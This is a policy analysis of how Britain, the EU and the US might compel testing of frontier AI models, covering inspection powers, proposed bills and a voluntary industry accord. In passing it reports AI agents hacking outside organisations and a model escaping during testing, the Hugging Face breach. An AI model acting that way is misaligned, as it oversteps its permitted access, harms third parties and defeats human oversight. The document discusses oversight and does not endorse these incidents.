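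A separate regulator would let testers keep working closely with developers while other officials decided whether to delay a release or impose a fine. ControlAI, a British campaign group, would rather make the institute the regulator, which would give the legal powers to the body that already has the expertise. Even with a separate regulator, developers may withhold information from the testers if everything they share can reach the regulator. A law could limit what the testers pass on, for example to final test results and evidence of immediate danger. The regulator would also need its own specialists, and the institutes already struggle to hire such people.

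Events in the United States suggest that the fear of inspectors losing developers' trust, while reasonable, is easy to overstate. In June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked two of Anthropic's models, but in July Anthropic was still working with the department's testing centre. The company may have felt it had little choice, though, and outsiders can't tell whether its engineers became less open.

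Private audits would bring in more testers and make the companies pay for them. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, compares AI with medicine, where drug companies must run clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration. However, a company may choose its auditors as well as pay them, which creates a conflict of interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would remove much of this conflict.

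### What the EU's AI Office has done with its powers

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, its AI Office can require a developer to provide documents and any other information needed to check that it is obeying the law. If this information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The Commission can also restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The largest fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

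Within a month, the office had used its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models already in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

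In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, links these requests to the summer's incidents, in which the companies' agents hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. In the same position, UK AISI could have asked again but could not have required the companies to disclose more.

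By early December there was no public record that the office had evaluated a model under Article 92, restricted one or fined anyone. Four months is early for a regulator, and a request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law. The small size of the team is more worrying. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). UK AISI, which has no enforcement duties, has about three times as many technical specialists.

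Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market, as happened at Hugging Face. On that reading, the office can act after an escape but has little power to prevent one. It would also be weakest before release, when the British institute does its most useful work.

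### Britain's promise, and the MPs' plan

In January 2025 the British government agreed with MPs that AI needed its own legislation. It promised to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models and to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). But ministers wanted this to strengthen voluntary cooperation rather than replace it.

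Almost two years later there was no such law. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said only that he would consider compulsory testing if it seemed likely to help, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. Ministers have not defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable.
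2. No public body has a legal right to see a model.
3. Nobody independent has to verify a developer's safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models are too weak.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before a release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. No authority can restrict or halt an unsafe release.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models.
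9. People harmed by AI lack adequate ways to hold someone liable.
10. Whistleblowers lack protection.

The committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from UK AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers and Law. Developers had assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it.

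The committee's case for a separate regulator is mainly about accountability. The MPs would let ministers decide how much risk society should accept, because that is a political choice and ministers answer to Parliament. The institute would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Companies and the public would then know who had set a limit, on what evidence, and how to challenge it. The split would also help keep the tests informative. If the institute both tested models and banned them, it would have to defend its own tests whenever a company appealed, and might choose tests that were easy to defend in court over those that revealed most.

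The government had not formally replied by 6 December. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, came closest to doing so in a BBC interview that day. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just suggested that developers must allow independent testing, and the BBC asked Reynolds whether the law could force them to. According to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he replied that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it did, and that countries with rules but "no one to regulate" were no better off than those with companies and no rules.

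Reynolds is right that Britain gets models before release because companies choose to share them. But ministers could close four of the ten gaps without asking for any models, by defining unacceptable risks, requiring incident reports, clarifying liability and protecting whistleblowers. Developers already have to report incidents to the EU, as AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* notes, so sending a similar report to London would take them little extra work. There is also no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic has left the European market since the Commission gained its powers.

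### The American bills

American lawmakers have written more detailed plans. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, where the US centre already sits. A fourth bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's existing role into law.

| Bill | Who tests | Who may block a release | Role of the US centre |
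|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised in November | Independent verification organisations | The federal government | The new regulator would sit in the same department |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The federal government, whose approval every advanced model would need | The new regulator would sit in the same department |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary | Could limit how fast a developer's models improve |
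| AI Security and Innovation Act | The centre, under voluntary agreements | Nobody | Its present work, with a basis in law |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill that would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, one of its Democratic sponsors, published a revised plan in November that would keep stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with her, has not formally joined the revised plan. The plan sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend largely on how strict the verification organisations were.

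Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing system. Requiring approval for every release gives the government the clearest control, but officials would need a defensible reason to refuse a model. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, 2026) reports that, according to outside evaluators and the companies themselves, current tests are far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. A regulator with weak tests might approve almost everything, or refuse models for reasons that have little to do with safety.

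The SAFE AI Act, introduced by two Democrats and a Republican, is the strongest of the bills. It would have government evaluators test a model before its developer used it internally, as well as before public release. This matters because several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but it covers only incidents outside structured tests. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it would probably not have covered that breach.

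The SAFE AI Act would also let the centre require human oversight and limit the growth of a developer's models or of the resources used to build them. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. This would be a major change for the centre, which currently has no legal power over anyone.

Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. UK AISI estimated in February that AI's time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold (2^(18/4.7)) before most of the rules applied.

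The AI Security and Innovation Act is much more modest. It would make the centre harder to abolish, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST, as Transformer reported. An earlier draft law would have authorised $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Developers could still refuse to take part, and officials could still ignore the results. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let the centre ask developers how much AI research their systems do without human review, but participation would also be voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*.

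Some developers also want a law and have proposed their own terms. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the government should be able to block unsafe models and that independent evaluators should work inside companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. His support weakens the argument that developers would never accept inspectors.

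The bill Anthropic privately showed to lawmakers was narrower. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these limits after a single letter shut off two of its models in June. But requiring a judge's approval would also protect companies from an administration that used safety as a pretext.

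None of these bills had become law by early December. In January Democrats will take control of both chambers, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They can then hold hearings and bring bills to a vote, but most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Donald Trump could veto any that Congress passed.

### The White House accord and private auditors

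Trump prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an external auditor to assess them, and appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports. The accord also suggests that turning these steps into law over time may make sense (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

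Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that the accord contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

At a meeting with the White House's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to hold the board meetings by then (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Four weeks is little time to choose an auditor, so companies will probably turn to firms they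 already know.

The choice of auditor is also political. Many evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that these ties had made Trump's officials suspicious of the evaluators. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". A government that licensed auditors could exclude incompetent ones, but also people whose views it disliked.

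Kumari, in *US AI accord*, noted that the accord does not create a government auditor or prescribe a method of testing. The US centre could still test for weapons risks, which private auditors generally lack the secret knowledge to do, and examine Chinese models whose developers did not sign, which the auditors have no contract to do. It could also retest a sample of audited models and publish how often the auditors had missed something serious, which would give them a reason to be thorough even though their customers pay them. Some auditors have already met the centre's staff.

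### Could a national law reach models built abroad?

A country can make testing a condition of selling a model to its people. This is the basis of the EU's power over American developers, and it works as long as they would rather comply than lose the market. Britain could do the same, but its market is smaller, so a developer might be more willing to launch there late or not at all.

A national law is much less effective when a developer never offers its model in the country. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a British right of access tied to sales would not have covered it, and could not have overridden an American export order. A regulator can easily get access to an open-weight model but would find it hard to control, although it could still stop local companies from building the model into their products.

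British testers' early access to models may therefore depend more on American law than on British law. If Congress made testing compulsory, it could also require evaluators to share their findings with allied governments. RUSI distinguishes between governments that want to see and assess a model themselves and independent evaluators who test it to provide assurance. An evaluator in California could send the same report to London, Brussels and Tokyo without the model leaving the country. But those governments would have to trust the evaluator, and they couldn't test the model themselves to find what it had missed.

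Britain's other route is an international agreement. The Commons committee wants ministers to publish, within three months, their aims for the 2027 G20 presidency, including cooperation on access to models, safety assessments and incident reports. It also says negotiations must not delay safeguards at home. Britain needs American cooperation to test an unreleased American model, but it can on its own protect whistleblowers who work in Britain and require companies that operate there to report incidents.
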